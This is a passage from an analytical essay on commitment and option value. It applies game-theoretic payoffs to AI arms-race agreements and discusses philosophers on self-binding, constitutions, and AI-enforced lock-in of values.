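A penalty leaves more freedom than a ban because it deters an action in ordinary times but still allows it in extreme ones. If both states in the earlier arms race accept a penalty of 2 for racing, racing alone yields 2, less than the 3 from mutual restraint, and racing together yields −1, less than the 0 from holding back alone, so each does better to hold back. If an emergency then makes racing worth 10 to one of them, it can race and still get 8 after the penalty. A rival may find this worrying, because an opportunity to dominate it would also be an extreme case.

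Inspection mostly helps the other methods work, since someone has to notice cheating before anyone can punish it. But it removes the option of keeping secrets, and AI developers value their secrets highly.

Retaliation, penalties and inspection work only if the other side can still act after someone cheats. As Patell and Guest point out, states usually hold one another to account through repeated dealings, which require later opportunities to respond. A state that had gained a decisive advantage might leave its rivals no such opportunity, and they would then have to rely on it being unable or unwilling to exploit them. The claim that credibility requires a closed option is therefore close to true when a single act of cheating could settle the contest, but much weaker when a cheater gains only a few months' lead.

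### Options that only a group can have

The argument also assumes that a single party holds all the options. In a prisoner's dilemma between two states, each is free to hold back, but neither will while the other is free to race. They therefore can't reach mutual restraint, even though it is a possible outcome.

This matters most when the parties expect to learn something. Suppose two states will find out next year whether a new kind of AI system is dangerous, and they think there is a 30 per cent chance that it is. If the systems are safe, both states will develop them and get 5 each. If the systems are dangerous, the states will be in the prisoner's dilemma just described. Never developing them is worth 3 to each state in either case.

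| Agreement | If the systems are safe | If they are dangerous | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1 | 3.8 |
| A permanent ban | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| A binding halt only if they are dangerous | 5 | 3 | 4.4 |

The quasi-option value of waiting comes from being able to act on what one learns. Without an agreement, the states race no matter what they learn, so new information has no value to them. Because each state has kept its own freedom, they have no way to stop together.

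Giving up an option does not always defeat the aim of keeping options open, because it can create a new one. When two states agree to halt if the systems prove dangerous, each gives up its freedom to race in that case, but together they gain an ability to pause that they didn't have before.

The objection applies better to a permanent ban. With these payoffs, a ban is worse than no agreement unless the chance of danger is above 50 per cent, and it is always worse than an agreement that works as planned. But a warning may come too late. If dangerous systems would then cause a catastrophe worth −20 to each state, the ban is better than waiting when the chance of a late warning is above about 20 per cent. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, calls on humanity to "close the gates" to artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. People who expect no usable warning have good reason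 to want this done early, though those who trust the warning signs will prefer an ability to pause.

Keeping options open can't mean keeping every option. Patell and Guest respond to the complaint that restraint is a concession to adversaries. They argue that the United States would lose the ability to threaten other countries' survival, and that it should accept this if keeping that ability isn't worth the risk of a preventive war. They note that American planners at times chose to arrange their nuclear forces for stability instead of the capacity to win during the Cold War.

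### Closures that outlast their reasons

Defenders of open options can reply that an agreement may last long after anyone needs it. Suppose the two states halt, and ten years later researchers find a way to make the systems safe. Each state would now get 5 from developing them. But if ending the halt requires both states' consent, either can block it. A state whose existing systems already put it ahead might get 6 from continuing the halt, because its rival can't catch up. It would refuse to end the halt and could keep citing the old danger as its reason.

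One remedy is to let either state end the halt for both, with enough notice that neither gets a head start. While the danger lasts, ending the halt would reduce each state's payoff from 3 to 1, so neither does it. Once the danger has passed, the state that is behind will end the halt. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty similarly required six months' notice before withdrawal.

This works less well when the states are unequal. If the stronger state expected to win even a dangerous race, it might value the race at 3.5 and would then end the halt while the danger remained. The rule that protects the weaker state from a permanent halt also makes the halt easier for the stronger state to abandon. There is no obvious way to write a rule that lets states leave the halt only for good reasons, unless someone both sides trust can judge those reasons.

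A treaty that closes off an option can preserve the ranking of countries that existed when it began. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967. Its members first agreed to it for 25 years, then extended it indefinitely in 1995. It has probably helped keep the number of nuclear powers small, which also benefits countries without the weapons, but India refused to join because it saw the bargain as unequal. An AI agreement could have the same fault. The halt that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose would let members keep existing AI systems, which favours the countries that have the best ones.

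### When merely having an option does harm

Philosophers have drawn a more general conclusion from Schelling. Pomona College's *Dworkin on Choice*, a note for a philosophy course, explains why more choice seems always to be better. A person who doesn't want an extra option can ignore it, and a person who does want it gains. Gerald Dworkin, an American philosopher, argued against this in his 1982 essay *Is more choice better than less?*

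Stanners's (2017) doctoral thesis, *Would the Permitting of Physician Assisted Suicide be a Desirable Extension*, sorts Dworkin's cases into seven kinds of harm, some of which need no opponent. Comparing options takes effort. A new medical test can lead people to hold a pregnant woman responsible for an outcome they once put down to luck. If many others take up an option, someone who doesn't want it may feel pressure to conform. A new option can also spoil an old one. Dworkin cites Richard Titmuss's claim that giving blood means something different once people can sell it. Some people would rather not have options that tempt them, and some options are unfair to have at all, such as a rich man's chance to buy his way out of conscription.

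The list also includes the kind of case Schelling discusses. A bank teller is safer not knowing the combination of the safe, because knowing it makes the teller worth threatening.

These examples are consistent with the proof that a person choosing alone can't gain from having fewer options, because they break its assumptions. Temptation changes the person's aims, the market in blood changes the value of an existing option, choosing takes effort that the proof leaves out, and the bank teller isn't choosing alone.

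Velleman (1992), in *Against the Right to Die*, stresses that an option can harm even someone who makes the best possible use of it. One of his examples is a union leader whose members won't accept a pay cut. Suppose management then settles at the current wage, which is worth 10 to the union. If the members let him offer a cut, management insists on one, and he must choose between a cut worth 7 to the union and a strike worth 4. He rightly chooses the cut, but the union ends up 3 worse off than if he had been unable to offer one.

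A dinner invitation can leave the guest worse off even when nobody is bargaining. Before he is invited, he stays at home by default. Afterwards he can accept or refuse, but "he can no longer have the status quo without choosing it". Staying at home is now worse only because he has to choose it, and if refusing is awkward enough, he will accept and still wish that nobody had asked. This goes further than Schelling, because nobody is exploiting the guest.

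Velleman applied this to proposals for a legal right to euthanasia. He argued that even if patients never chose wrongly, a formal option to die could harm some of them. People normally treat being alive as a given, but a patient with the option may have to justify staying alive to relatives who bear much of the burden of care. Velleman believed that death can sometimes benefit a patient, and he was open to letting physicians assist with the patient's consent, but he objected to making the option a right. He drew no final conclusion about policy.

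In a later version of *Against the Right to Die*, Velleman compares this right with a right to duel in a society obsessed with honour. A man who is allowed to duel loses face if he refuses, but an effective ban lets him refuse without losing face. Velleman argues that the offer itself does the harm, not that people would choose badly, so he denies that his argument is paternalistic.

How much harm the option does depends on other people's attitudes. A patient would have little to justify in a society that didn't think a life of dependence needed an excuse. Other patients would welcome the option and lose something if nobody offered it, and the argument doesn't establish how many patients would be harmed and how many would be helped. As Velleman says, asking people whether they want the option can do the same harm as offering it, so somebody else has to decide for them. The defender at the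 bridge is in a better position because he can judge for himself whether to burn it.

### Whether options have value of their own

Dworkin's and Velleman's cases refute the claim that an extra option always leaves its holder better off. They don't show that options are valuable only for what they lead to, because a person might value being free to choose for its own sake and still lose more from having an extra option than that freedom is worth.

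Suppose the defender in the bridge game values the freedom to retreat at 0.3 for its own sake. Keeping the bridge is then worth 1.3 to him instead of 1, which is still less than the 2 he gets without it, so he should burn it. If he values that freedom at 1.5, keeping the bridge is worth 2.5, and he should keep it even though he will have to give up his ground. Schelling's result concerns the payoffs of 1 and 2 and doesn't determine how much to add for the freedom.

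Anyone who thinks the right amount is zero needs a separate argument, such as the one in Gustafsson's *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* (2020). Gustafsson sets out five conditions that he thinks must hold if freedom of choice is valuable for its own sake, and derives a paradox from them. One condition is that a set of options has some value of this kind if rational people could disagree about which option is best. His argument concerns the logic of value and involves no rivals or threats.

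A more moderate view is that extra choice stops mattering once people have enough. *Do we have too much choice*, a 2025 article in *Economics & Philosophy*, calls this the Sufficiency View and counts Dworkin among the writers who seem to assume it. The article sets the sufficient level not far from what well-off citizens of rich liberal countries have today. The Sufficiency View has little to do with Schelling's point, since the defender at the bridge has only two options and still does better with one.

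### Binding oneself and binding one's successors

The defender who burns his bridge bears the loss from his own choice, but treaties and constitutions also take options from people who had no part in making them. Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that it is as unjust for the dead to impose laws on the living as for one country to impose them on another (Bertram, 2004, *If the past is another country, how about a declaration of independence?*). Dorf (2012) notes that Jefferson wanted all laws to lapse with each generation, but thinks basic rules such as terms of office can easily be worth the options they take from later generations. Rights that are hard to amend need more justification, because they restrict what later generations can decide.

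One traditional justification for constitutions is that a nation binds itself as a sensible person would. In Homer's story, Ulysses wants to hear the sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them not to release him, however much he begs. The philosopher Jon Elster made this the standard image of self-binding in a 1979 book, and many writers have applied it to constitutions.

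The comparison between nations and individuals is old. A chapter of *Ulysses Unbound* quotes Spinoza on the Persian kings in the Book of Daniel, who couldn't repeal their own laws. The story shows a danger of self-binding. Officials who want to destroy Daniel persuade the king to sign a decree, which he then can't revoke to save Daniel from the lions.

In *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) gave up his earlier view that constitution-making is essentially self-binding. The historian Jens Arup Seip had told him, "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster found this too stark, but closer to the truth than his earlier view. He noted that even Ulysses constrained others, by putting wax in his rowers' ears.

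In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, Holmes (1988) asked how a government that rests on consent can have rules that pre-empt the consent of later citizens. According to Kis (2009), in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, Holmes answered that individuals can't decide anything together until they have a procedure for deciding. If the procedure were always open to challenge, later generations couldn't settle anything else. Founders who fix the procedure therefore enable their successors to act.

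The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron replied that fixing a procedure isn't really self-binding, since the procedure doesn't rule out any particular decision. He had several objections to constitutions that do rule out decisions and rely on judges to enforce the limits:

- Ulysses knows that he will be out of his mind near the sirens. Later citizens who disagree with the founders may be perfectly sane, and nothing makes the founders' majority the true voice of the nation.
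- Ulysses's crew carry out an exact order. Judges have to interpret abstract principles, so they make decisions of their own.
- Panics pass quickly, so a compulsory delay would protect against them and leave the majority in charge.

Kis answers that the first two objections would also count against elected parliaments, which Waldron supports. A parliament can disagree with most citizens, and its members don't take exact orders from them. Kis adds that a community can reasonably tie itself to the procedure most likely to produce good decisions, even if nobody expects to go mad.

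This is a good defence of a community that binds its own present members, but it is weaker when the members change. If amending a constitution takes a two-thirds vote, just over a third of living citizens can keep a rule in force against all the others, even though no living citizen voted for it. The rule may still be good, but its defenders need to show that it is good for the people now living under it, and saying that the nation bound itself doesn't show that.

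### Successors and AI agreements

An American promise of restraint in AI would mainly be a promise about later governments, because a rival that trusts today's leaders may still fear the next ones, as Patell and Guest note. Today's leaders may not want to dominate anyone, in which case the commitment would take few options from them and work by restricting their successors, much as Seip's remark would suggest.

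Removing an option can benefit the government that does it and harm later ones. Suppose a government avoids an attack by burning a bridge and gains 1, but each of the next ten governments loses 0.2 because the bridge is gone. Together they lose 2, but a government that counts only its own result will still burn the bridge. However, if the attack would have destroyed the country, the later governments exist only because the bridge was burned.

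Racing also takes options from later people. A generation that clears an ancient forest or builds an AI system that nobody can control has decided for everyone after it. Jefferson's complaint therefore applies to both sides of the argument about AI, and most strongly to steps that later people can't reverse.

Jefferson's remedy, an expiry date, wouldn't help, because a promise that ends with the current American government won't reassure a rival that fears the next one. Here coordination does conflict with keeping options open, but the conflict is less severe for agreements that resemble Holmes's procedures. Unlike a permanent ban, a treaty that creates a joint power to halt and resume development lets later governments decide when to use it.

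### Commitments that AI could keep in force

Commitments between states have so far been weakened by their dependence on people to carry them out. Governments change, officials reinterpret the rules and parliaments repeal them. A treaty with a 1 per cent chance of ending each year has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century and about a 5 per cent chance of lasting three centuries.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and lock-in* that artificial general intelligence could remove this weakness. They think it would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed specification of almost any set of values perfectly, far into the future. They also think it would make it feasible to build AI-run institutions that would very probably pursue those values competently for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. To have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a million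 years, an institution needs an annual chance of failure of about 1 in 10 million, which no human government has come near.

Such institutions could solve the hardest problem with promises of restraint, which is that the next president might break them. A rival would not have to worry about this if AI systems that no president could alter enforced the promise. These institutions would also meet Waldron's objection about judges, since an AI system with a precise enough record of the founders' intentions could carry them out as exactly as Ulysses's crew carried out his orders. But they would make his objection about disagreement much more serious. Citizens can now soften an old rule by reinterpreting it, and an enforcer that never departed from the original meaning would prevent this.

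Finnveden and colleagues say the technology could preserve a wide variety of values. It wouldn't favour good ones over bad ones, so the outcome would depend on who wrote the specification. A state or company with a long lead would be well placed to write it. Developers can't yet make AI systems refuse reliably, let alone hold one set of goals for a million years, so anyone who tried this with current methods might lock in something nobody intended.

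An AI-enforced agreement could include a procedure for changing it. If later generations can use that procedure freely, a rival still has to trust them, so automatic enforcement adds less security than it seems to. If they can't use it, they can't correct the founders' mistakes.
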